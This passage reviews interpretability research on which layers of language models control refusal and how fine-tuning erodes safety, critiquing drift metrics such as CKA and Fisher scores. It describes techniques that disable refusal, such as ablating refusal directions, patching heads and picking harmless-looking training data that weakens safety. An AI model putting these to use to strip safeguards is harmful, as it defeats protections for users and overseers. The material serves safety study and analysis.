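*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a method for filtering fine-tuning data. LARF scales the weights of one layer at a time to find the layer that affects refusal most, which avoids having to decide where a band of layers ends. It then uses that layer's hidden states to find training examples that look harmless but weaken safety.

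To find the layer, they strengthen and weaken each candidate by 10% and by 20%, and count refusals on 110 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding verbs. The sensitivity of layer $\ell$ is

$$k_\ell=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha)-c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $c_\ell^{+}$ and $c_\ell^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals with the layer strengthened and weakened. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 13 of 32 had the highest sensitivity, 370. This corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals at 10% or 74 at 20%, so a modest change to one layer altered the answers to at least a third of the prompts. Above 20%, many layers stopped following the earlier trend, which Li, Li and colleagues put down to the model becoming confused.

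The same procedure selected layer 13 in Llama 3.1, layer 16 in Mistral-v0.2, layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 21 in Phi-3-mini and layer 25 in Qwen2. The Phi-3-mini layer is six layers past the end of the band that Li, Yao and colleagues reported for that model. The Qwen2 layer is the clearest exception to a middle-layer location, at about 89% of depth if this version has 28 layers.

Li, Li and colleagues also started the search at layer 11 because, following the safety-layers paper, they assumed that earlier layers have no safety awareness. LARF therefore could not have selected layers 6 to 10, which make up most of the published band for Llama 3, so the agreement between the two methods on that model is weaker than it appears.

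Li, Li and colleagues also checked the choice of layer without relying on scaling. They paired each of 100 harmful instructions with a refusal and with a harmful answer, then averaged each group's hidden states at the final token. They scored every Alpaca example by its cosine similarity to the harmful-answer average minus its similarity to the refusal average. A high score indicates that an example may degrade safety, even though its content is harmless.

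Researchers scored training examples using the hidden states of each layer from 11 to 31 of Llama 3, one layer at a time, and each time fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. The examples chosen with layer 13 reduced safety the most on all three benchmarks. On HarmBench, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 9.5% to 35.5%, compared with 15.0% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%.

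This is good evidence that layer 13 carries information relevant to how fine-tuning affects refusal, but it is less clear what that information is. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples for Llama 3, 516 had point-by-point answers, compared with about 276 in an average thousand, and their answers were more than twice as long as usual. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that such answers disrupt the model's tendency to give short refusals. The score may therefore partly reflect the form of an answer, and the best layer for detecting that form need not be the layer that makes the model refuse.

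Filtering with LARF helped more on some datasets than on others. Removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from a set of 10,000 programming examples cut Llama 3's rate of maximally harmful answers on DirectHarm4, another benchmark, to 22%, compared with 28% after removing random examples. With medical questions, the difference was only half a percentage point.

### Refusal does not depend on one layer

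Copying weights between models gives another estimate of this depth. If refusal transfers with a layer's weights, those weights help produce it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this in two model families and found that feed-forward weights accounted for most of the refusal behaviour that transferred. Layers 8 to 11, in the middle of the network, repeatedly stood out, though they did not contribute equally. This range agrees fairly well with the bands for the two Llama models in the safety-layers paper, and the method doesn't rely on counting refusals under artificial scaling.

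But an important layer may not be necessary. The LessWrong post *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* describes a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction at every layer, whereas this experiment computed a separate refusal direction for each layer and removed it there. Skipping layer 12 did not change the result, even though removing layer 12's direction at all layers is enough to disable refusal. Layer 12 is thus a good place to find a refusal direction, but other layers carry it too.

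Different parts of a refusal may also arise at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer model, into two components. Steering with one makes the model talk about the safety of the content, while steering with the other produces what the paper calls "meta-style deflection". The deflection component has an effect from layer 9 through layer 31, but the content-safety component doesn't take effect until layer 20.

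When the researchers removed the content-safety component at layer 31, the model's answers shifted from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous. The late layers in this model therefore influence how a refusal is worded as well as whether it occurs. Counting refusals by keyword could mistake such a change of wording for a loss of refusal.

Two patching studies give the most direct evidence that late layers produce refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched individual attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention component, in a Llama model. Only patches in late layers changed refusal to compliance, and the five most effective heads were in layers 25 to 30. Steering layer 30 alone reduced over-refusal from 55% to 17.55%.

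However, patching rarely changed the outcome. The best heads changed 3 of 49 over-refusals, and none of the 15 heads changed any of 10 refusals of harmful prompts. The paper concludes that refusal probably depends on circuits spread over many layers. The steering result is larger but harder to interpret, because a vector added so close to the output can raise or lower the scores of refusal words almost directly. Steering at layer 30 can suppress refusal, but this would be possible even if the decision came from layer 12.

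In seven cases where a 64-layer model refused a statement, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) replaced hidden states at layers 51 to 55 with those from the same content phrased as a question. Replacing the states of a 22-token region removed the refusal in all seven cases at each of the five layers. Replacing only the final token's state removed it in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Even at 80% of depth, the final token's state didn't always determine whether the model refused, perhaps because later layers and later words could still draw on the earlier tokens. The paper notes that patching other layers may also work, so these results don't show that refusal begins at layer 51.

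### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Some of the disagreement over depth arises because it is easy to confuse whether a request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. On ordinary test prompts, a chat model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so any measure that separates the two groups could reflect either property. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two properties by also including harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

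*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* examines the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template. At each position, it checks whether requests the model wrongly accepted or refused lie closer to the refused harmful requests or to the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the request, the states group by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model goes on to accept still lies closer to the other harmful requests. That same request lies closer to the accepted ones at the end of the template, where the states group by the model's behaviour. In a LessWrong post on the paper, the researchers add that deleting the template tokens after the request makes a model refuse far fewer harmful instructions, so refusal may often form at those tokens.

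Computing a direction at each position gives one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the two are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so that test alone cannot distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The two directions now had different effects:

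| Request | Normal answer | After steering with harmfulness | After steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The bomb example is more informative than the cake example. If the refusal direction represented "this is harmful", adding it would have reinforced the answer "Certainly". The model answered "No" instead, as if the direction promoted negative or refusing words regardless of the question. The model would have answered "No" to the cake question anyway, so that result fits several explanations.

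A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, which is to trigger words that models use when they refuse. It remains open whether the model also has a more general representation of declining a request. The experiment still supports the main claim, because the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm and the refusal direction did not do so consistently.

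This helps explain why studies report such different depths. A probe on the last token of the request can detect harm in early layers, because the relevant words are nearby and the model need not have chosen a response yet. A probe on the last template token may pick up the coming refusal, which depends on an assessment of the request and so should appear in later layers. Li, Yao and colleagues computed their cosine curves at the last token of the prompt, using malicious questions that aligned models normally refuse, so the gap between the curves could come from harmfulness, refusal or both.

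The choice of token does not explain everything. On this account, adding the chat template should move the best last-token layer later, but in Llorente-Saguer's comparison it did so clearly in only one of four models.

### Reported layers compared

Most estimates from scaling and transplanting weights fall in the early-middle or middle layers. Patching also works in the last third, but this does not rule out an earlier origin. The Qwen2 result is harder to attribute to a difference in method, because LARF used the same procedure on Qwen2 as on the other models. The depths below use each study's own layer numbers. LARF counts from 0, and counting from 1 would move the estimates for Qwen2.5 and Phi-3-mini just into the last third.

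| Study | Method | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Cosine gap, then scaling a band | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 19–38% |
| | | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 | 19–44% |
| | | gemma-2b-it | 6–11 of 18 | 33–61% |
| | | Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 34–47% |
| Li, Su and colleagues | Scaling a band, new prompts | Llama-2-7b-chat | Band ends at 16, 20, 24 or 29 of 32 | 50–91% |
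| | | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Band ends at 13, 16 or 28 of 32 | 41–88% |
| Li, Li and colleagues (LARF) | Scaling single layers from 11 onwards | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| | | Mistral-v0.2 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| | | Phi-3-mini | 21 of 32 | 66% |
| | | Qwen2 | 25, probably of 28 | 89% |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Transplanting weights | Two model families | 8–11 | Mid-depth |
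| *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* | Removing directions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Direction from 12 of 32 works; no single layer is necessary | 38% |
| *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* | Steering and removing components | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Effects start at 9 and 20 of 42 | 21% and 48% |
| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | Patching attention heads | A Llama model | 25–30, probably of 32 | 78–94% |
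| *Question, Then Affirm* | Patching hidden states | A 64-layer model | 51–55 of 64 | 80–86% |

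## How drift is measured layer by layer

Scaling, steering and patching show which layers matter for refusal in a model as released. To test the claim that hidden states move most in late layers, researchers run a fixed set of prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and record the hidden states at each layer. They then compute one score per layer and plot the scores against depth to get a drift profile.

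The simplest score is the average distance that a layer's hidden states move:

$$D_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_\ell(x_i;\theta)-h_\ell(x_i;\theta_0)\rVert$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\theta$ is the fine-tuned weights. Subtracting the two vectors makes sense because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the original, so each coordinate should still play much the same role. The coordinates of two separately trained models would not correspond in this way.

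Studies differ considerably in the prompts, tokens and layers they use. Hossain and colleagues used 80 prompts and measured the hidden state at the last token. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, also used the last token, but measured it at every layer, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used 290 mathematical and relational inputs at seven relative depths and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. Averaging can hide a change at a single position. If only the last token of a 20-token prompt moves, by a distance of 10, the average moves by 0.5.

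### What a distance can hide

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Harmful prompts sit at (3, 1) and benign ones at (−3, 1), and the rest of the model treats a prompt as harmful if its first coordinate is above 0. Fine-tuning could then move the hidden states in several ways:

| Change | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Drift | Distance between classes | Result with the threshold still at 0 |
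|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | 0 | 6 | Both correct |
| Shift by (4, 0) | (7, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 6 | Both called harmful |
| Squeeze | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | Both correct, by a small margin |
| Swap | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | 6 | 6 | Both wrong |

The shift leaves the classes as far apart as before, so a newly trained probe would separate them perfectly, but the model now classifies every prompt as harmful. The squeeze produces less drift but damages the separation more, since small differences between prompts could now push some of them across the threshold. The amount of drift therefore doesn't show whether damage has occurred or what kind it is.

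Distances are also hard to compare between layers, because hidden states get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth by assuming that each layer adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream. The expected squared length after $L$ layers is then $L$, so the length is about $\sqrt{L}$, or 2.8 after layer 8 and 5.7 after layer 32. A 10% change would therefore register as a drift of 0.28 at layer 8 and 0.57 at layer 32.

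Growth is much steeper in real models, partly because a later layer has to add a larger vector to influence a sum that is already long. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the sum's length often increases by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Raw distances will therefore tend to rise towards the output even if fine-tuning changes every layer in the same proportion.

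A large distance may also have little effect on the computation. In most current models, each layer normalises its input, so the direction of a hidden state matters far more than its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. If a state moves from (3, 1) to (30, 10), the distance is 28.5, but the direction is the same, so the next layer computes nearly the same update. Dividing each distance by the length of the original hidden state removes most of the effect of depth, and cosine similarity removes the effect of length altogether because it compares only directions.

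### The safety subspace and the drift ratio

Much of what fine-tuning changes has nothing to do with safety. Hossain and colleagues therefore measure movement only within a safety subspace, a set of 32 directions computed from the original model at each layer. They subtract the average harmful hidden state from every harmful one, and the average benign state from every benign one. They stack the results in a matrix and add 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 5:

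$$A_\ell=\begin{bmatrix}\tilde H^{\text{harmful}}_\ell\\[2pt] \tilde H^{\text{benign}}_\ell\\[2pt] 5\cdot\mathbf{1}_{32}\,(\mu^{\text{harmful}}_\ell-\mu^{\text{benign}}_\ell)^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

Each $\tilde H$ holds the centred hidden states of one class, one per row, and each $\mu$ is a class average. The researchers then apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each. The first 32 directions form the rows of a matrix $U_\ell$. Safety drift is the average distance moved within them, and the drift ratio divides this by the average distance moved in all directions:

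$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert U_\ell\,(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0))\rVert \qquad \rho(\ell)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{safe}}(\ell)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\rVert}$$

Hossain and colleagues' layer-by-layer profile shows safety drift, which, unlike the drift ratio, does not cancel the growth in length with depth.

The name "safety subspace" is also too broad, because only the first of the 32 directions is included for separating harmful from benign prompts. Hossain and colleagues describe all 32 as the most discriminative between the two. The 32 scaled copies contribute 800 times the squared length of the mean difference, which makes the first direction almost identical to the mean difference. The other 31 directions come mainly from the centred rows, which, with the class averages removed, contain only differences between prompts with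 the same label, such as a request about ransomware and one about making fentanyl.

The small number of prompts makes this worse. The 80 slots hold 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different benign ones, and the rest are repeats. These 58 prompts can vary along at most 57 directions: 37 among the harmful prompts, 19 among the benign ones and one between the two averages. The subspace keeps more than half of these directions, so it captures much of what distinguishes the prompts from one another, including their topics.

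Even the mean difference may reflect more than harm, because the benign prompts are factual queries while the harmful ones cover subjects such as weapons, hacking and fraud. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes trained on such contrasts also relied on wording. When the benign prompts came from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and the malicious ones from AdvBench, accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5% on a cleaned version of the malicious prompts. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instructions, so a change in how a model processes instructions could be measured as safety drift.

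The drift ratio compares lengths, and perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the fractions inside and outside the subspace don't add up to 1. If 0.77 of a movement's length lies inside the subspace, 0.64 lies outside it, and the part inside accounts for 59% of the squared length. Hossain and colleagues, who report a ratio of 0.77 for one model, interpret it as 77% of all change lying within the subspace.

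Whether 0.77 is high depends on the baseline. A random 32-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would capture about $\sqrt{32/4096}$, or 0.09, of a movement's length. The reported value is far higher, but a random subspace is a weak baseline because hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, and singular value decomposition selects directions with a lot of variation. A better baseline would use the same procedure with labels unrelated to harm, such as history questions and geography questions. If that subspace also gave a ratio near 0.77, there would be little reason to think that fine-tuning targets safety.

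### Scores for separation and arrangement

The Fisher score measures how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within them:

$$\text{FS}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\mu^{\text{harmful}}_\ell-\mu^{\text{benign}}_\ell\rVert}{\sigma^{\text{harmful}}_\ell+\sigma^{\text{benign}}_\ell}$$

Each $\sigma$ is the average distance between a class's hidden states and their mean. Suppose the two-dimensional example has two harmful prompts, at (3, 2) and (3, 0), and two benign ones, at (−3, 2) and (−3, 0). The class means are 6 apart and each spread is 1, so the score is 6/2 = 3. The score stays at 3 after the shift and the swap but falls to 0.5 after the squeeze.

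This version of the score counts spread in every direction, so it can be very low for classes that a probe separates easily. Suppose two class averages are 6 apart in 4,096 dimensions, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Each class's spread is then about 64, and the score is about 0.05. But along the line between them, the averages are 6 standard deviations apart, which is enough for almost perfect classification. A Fisher score is therefore more useful for comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning than for judging whether the classes overlap.

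Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the arrangement of all the prompts without using labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, with one row per prompt and each column shifted to have a mean of 0. Then

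$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number results from taking the dot product of every pair of prompts in each model and comparing the two tables of dot products. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Rotating all the hidden states or multiplying them by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should change when the hidden states are stretched along individual directions. A score that no invertible linear transformation changes can't distinguish between any two sets of hidden states with at least as many dimensions as prompts. In studies of drift, hidden states usually have far more dimensions than there are prompts.

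With one harmful and one benign prompt, CKA is 1 after the shift, the squeeze and the swap, because two centred points always lie opposite each other and CKA ignores the distance between them. With the four prompts above, the squeeze lowers CKA to 0.35 because it shrinks the distance between the classes but not the spread within them. CKA is still 1 after the shift, when the model misclassifies half the prompts, and after the swap, when it misclassifies all of them.

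Procrustes distance, the main measure in Billa's study, has the same blind spot. Billa centres both matrices, scales each so that $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is 1, and rotates or reflects one to match the other as closely as possible:

$$\Delta_P=\min_{R}\,\lVert X-YR\rVert_F$$

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections $R$. The distance ranges from 0, when the arrangements are identical, to $\sqrt{2}$, when they are essentially uncorrelated. Ignoring rotation is reasonable for networks trained separately, because their coordinates have no shared meaning. It is riskier after light fine-tuning, because the later layers still have nearly the same weights as before. If a layer's hidden states rotate and the later layers don't adjust, the model's answers can change while CKA stays at 1 and Procrustes distance at 0.

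### When CKA is too low or too high

A low CKA does not necessarily mean that harmful and benign prompts have become harder to tell apart. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of a set of hidden states far enough in one direction can greatly reduce CKA, even when the same boundary still separates the classes with the same margin. A single outlier can do it. For one point moved very far from its original position, CKA approaches

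$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $\hat x$ is the outlier's original centred state and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions along which the states vary. With 64 prompts, 10 effective dimensions and an outlier of typical length, the limit is 0.05, although 63 of the 64 hidden states have not moved.

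CKA can also stay high when an important direction disappears, because the directions with the most variation dominate the score (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021). Suppose activations vary by topic with a standard deviation of 10 and, independently, by harmfulness with a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning erases the harmfulness direction, CKA is still 0.99995.

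CKA also tends to be too high when there are few prompts and many dimensions. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy and Zylberberg (2024) warn that the standard formula can then give high scores even to pairs of random matrices. Hossain and colleagues used 64 prompts for CKA. With that many prompts and 4,096 dimensions, two matrices of independent random numbers have an expected score of about 0.98. The bias should be smaller for real hidden states, which vary along far fewer directions, but it probably differs between layers and can distort a layer-by-layer profile.

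Corrected formulas reduce this bias but can't remove it entirely. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. The square of the measure they analyse does have one. That measure is the distance between the two tables of dot products, without dividing by their sizes, so it would again grow with the length of the hidden states. For error bars, they recommend bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on random resamples of the data. Bootstrapping becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it may well be in early layers that fine-tuning barely changes. They suggest a permutation test for such cases.

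### Scores that single out harmful prompts

None of the measures of arrangement shows whether a change affects harmful prompts in particular. Zhu and colleagues therefore compute CKA separately for harmful and harmless prompts and take the ratio of the two distances from 1:

$$r_{\text{CKA}}(\ell)=\frac{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}(\ell)}{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}(\ell)}$$

A value of 2 means fine-tuning changed the arrangement of the harmful prompts twice as much as that of the harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign of safety-specific change.

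The ratio is unstable where both distances are small. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it was similar at layer 6 (2.21) and layer 23 (2.27), but the CKA distance on harmful prompts was 0.024 at layer 6 and 0.181 at layer 23. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early peak as noise, which seems right, but the ratios alone give no reason to treat the two layers differently.

The ratio also doesn't measure the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, because each CKA score uses only one of the two groups. If fine-tuning moves every harmful prompt by the same vector, so that they all end up among the harmless ones, the model may lose the distinction completely. But the arrangement within each group is unchanged, so both CKA scores are 1 and the ratio is 0/0.

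Zhu and colleagues also measure displacement along a safety direction, which does register such a movement if it runs along that direction. They pair 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and average the difference between the resulting hidden states. Scaled to length 1, this average is the safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. The displacement is

$$d_\ell=(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0))\cdot\hat S_\ell$$

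A negative value means the hidden state has moved away from refusal. Positive and negative values can cancel when averaged across layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average across layers 20 to 26 was −0.013, while the average absolute value was 0.47. Values can also cancel when averaged over harmful and benign prompts. In the two-dimensional squeeze, harmful prompts move by −2.5 along the first coordinate and benign ones by +2.5. Zhu and colleagues avoid this second kind of cancellation by using only harmful prompts.

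Displacement is a raw distance, so it grows in magnitude with depth. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged −7.08 at layers 15 to 19 and −103.97 in the last three layers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this jump to the scale of the hidden states. They also used the same refusal sentence for all 520 prompts, which keeps style constant, but they acknowledge that the resulting direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

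A direction or subspace from the original model may no longer be the relevant one after fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore computes a new subspace from the fine-tuned model and measures how far it has turned:

$$\text{subspace drift}=1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*$$

$B_0$ and $B_t$ each have $k$ perpendicular unit vectors as columns, taken from before and after fine-tuning respectively. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ sums the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so the score is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. When $k = 1$, the score is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a related measure, the angle between harmfulness directions, and found an average of 54.4° after fine-tuning on harmful data. When $k = 1$, that angle corresponds to a subspace drift of 0.42.

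*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. Comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning can still miss this shift.

### Layers that nobody measured

Some studies reduce a profile to one number. Billa fits a straight line to the scores at the seven depths and reports its slope, which is positive if change increases towards the output. Very different profiles can have the same slope. A drift of 0 at the first six depths and 1 at the last gives a slope of 0.63, and so does a steady rise from 0.06 at 10% of depth to 0.63 at 100%. The slope also depends on the prompts. For one small model, Billa replaced the 290 inputs with Wikipedia sentences, and individual slopes changed by up to 29%, though the order of the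 training objectives stayed the same.

A profile also can't locate a change outside the layers it covers. Hossain and colleagues measured WildGuard at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31 of 32, so their measurements start at 63% of the model's depth and miss the layers where most scaling and weight-transplant experiments on chat models place refusal. A change that began at layer 12 might still be visible as drift at layer 20, but this profile could not show where it began.

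## What measured drift profiles show

Hossain and colleagues based their claim about late layers on a profile that covers little more than the last third of one guard model. Zhu and colleagues measured every layer of two chat models and found that hidden states do change most at the last layer, but the change specific to harmful prompts peaked earlier, between about 54 and 72% of depth. In the larger model, refusal recovered without the last three layers moving any less.

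### Three guard models before and after fine-tuning

Hossain and colleagues trained Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard for three passes over 2,000 Alpaca examples. They used LoRA at rank 8 with 32 examples per step, so each model received fewer than 200 updates. They counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching the outputs for keywords. They took the other measures at the last layer, using the 80 probe prompts for all but CKA, which used 64 of them.

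| Measure | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, before and after | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Outputs that neither refuse nor comply | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Safety drift | 48.64 | 45.99 | 17.21 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Cosine similarity to the original | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Fisher score, before and after | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
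| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute the differences to how concentrated each model's safety information is. In their view, Granite Guardian encodes safety in a few directions, which is efficient but brittle, and its drift ratio of 0.77 shows that training changed those directions most. They think LlamaGuard loses less because it spreads the information more widely. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell, so they suggest that training damaged how the model uses its hidden states to reach a decision.

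Three models are too few to test this explanation, and the drift ratio is the wrong measure for it. The ratio describes where hidden states moved during fine-tuning, but the explanation depends on how concentrated safety information was in the original model. WildGuard's ratio is also about midway between those of the other two models, yet Hossain and colleagues group it with LlamaGuard as a model with distributed safety information.

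They also argue that guard models are more fragile than chat models, because Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell by 85 points, while Qi and colleagues had earlier found drops of about 55 points in chat models. But in their Alpaca experiment, Qi and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were and did not count refusals, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model is more fragile.

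WildGuard's Fisher score rose after fine-tuning even though the distance between its class averages fell by 28%, because the spread within the classes fell even more. Dividing each distance by its score gives a combined spread of about 11.4 before fine-tuning and 7.9 after, a fall of 31%. The whole set of hidden states contracted, and the classes overlap about as much as before. Elsewhere the paper gives WildGuard Fisher scores of 0.118 and 0.153, which do not fit the values in the table, and it does not explain the difference.

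### What the refusal rates measure

The keyword search counts an output as a refusal only if it explicitly declines, so a guard model's correct verdict of "unsafe" would probably count as ambiguous. This may well be why LlamaGuard, before any fine-tuning, refused only 1 of the 20 harmful prompts and gave 18 ambiguous outputs. Its later rise to 3 refusals is almost no evidence of whether it recognises harm, and a change of two prompts could easily be chance.

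The same problem affects the models whose refusals fell. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers, so training on it teaches a guard model to answer requests instead of classifying them. The model could stop giving verdicts in its usual format while its hidden states still separated harmful prompts from benign ones. Checking this would require knowing how often each model labels harmful prompts as safe and benign prompts as unsafe, but Hossain and colleagues report neither rate.

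They did run WildGuard on four public sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with increases on all four sets. This is better evidence that WildGuard's outputs changed, though the test again treats a classifier's output as a reply to the user.

### Granite Guardian's exact zeros

Granite Guardian's result is the most dramatic and the least plausible. After fine-tuning, its CKA, cosine similarity, Fisher score and class distance are all exactly 0.00. Even severe damage would not normally produce this, because two groups of different prompts would still have slightly different averages, and with only 64 prompts, even unrelated sets of hidden states would usually have a CKA above zero.

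All four zeros would arise if every hidden state recorded after fine-tuning were a vector of zeros. This is an inference from the formulas; Hossain and colleagues do not report it. Both class averages would be zero, and so would the Fisher score and the distance between the averages. Cosine similarity and CKA would each require dividing zero by zero, which gives 0 in code that adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid an error.

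The drift values fit this explanation too. If the new hidden state is zero, the distance it has moved is simply the length of the original state:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert U\,h(x;\theta_0)\rVert \qquad\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert U\,h(x;\theta_0)\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert h(x;\theta_0)\rVert}$$

The fine-tuned weights no longer appear in either expression, so the ratio of 0.77 would measure how much of the original states' length lies in the safety subspace, not which directions training changed.

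A model that gave every prompt the same non-zero hidden state would also have a class distance and Fisher score of zero, and its CKA would again be zero divided by zero. But its cosine similarity to the original would be 0.00 only if the new vector happened to be at almost exactly a right angle to the old ones on average. In either case, the model would have lost the ability to tell any two prompts apart, which is a much more general failure than losing the boundary between harmful and benign. A numerical error during training could cause this failure and would also explain why all 20 outputs were ambiguous. A fault in the code that records hidden states could produce the zeros but not the ambiguous outputs. The lengths of the recorded states would show which case applies, but the paper does not give them.

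Without Granite Guardian, the study has one guard model whose refusals fell, from 7 of 20 prompts to 1, and one whose refusals rose slightly.

### The evidence for late drift in guard models

The depth claim also has problems. The paper lists the measured layers only for WildGuard. The first is layer 20 of 32, which is past the middle of the network, but Hossain and colleagues describe it as early and report minimal drift there. The profile also uses raw distances, which would tend to grow towards the output anyway.

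They cite a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues to support the idea that safety-relevant representations reside in late layers. That paper is about representation engineering, an approach that finds and manipulates concepts in a model's hidden states. They summarise it without mentioning depth, saying only that safety-relevant behaviours correspond to directions that researchers can identify and manipulate, which could be true at any layer. The citation as they use it therefore adds no evidence that these representations are in late layers.

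### A profile of every layer

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) on 10,000 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Each answer begins with a long thinking trace, in which a model works through the problem. A keyword search for harmful content flagged 1.5% of the examples, nearly all because they mentioned ricin in a scientific context.

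After training, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of the 300 harmful prompts in the HEx-PHI benchmark, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. Training on the same kind of data did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, and Gemma's rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0%. The layer profiles come only from the two models that became less safe, so they don't show whether an unaffected model would have a different profile.

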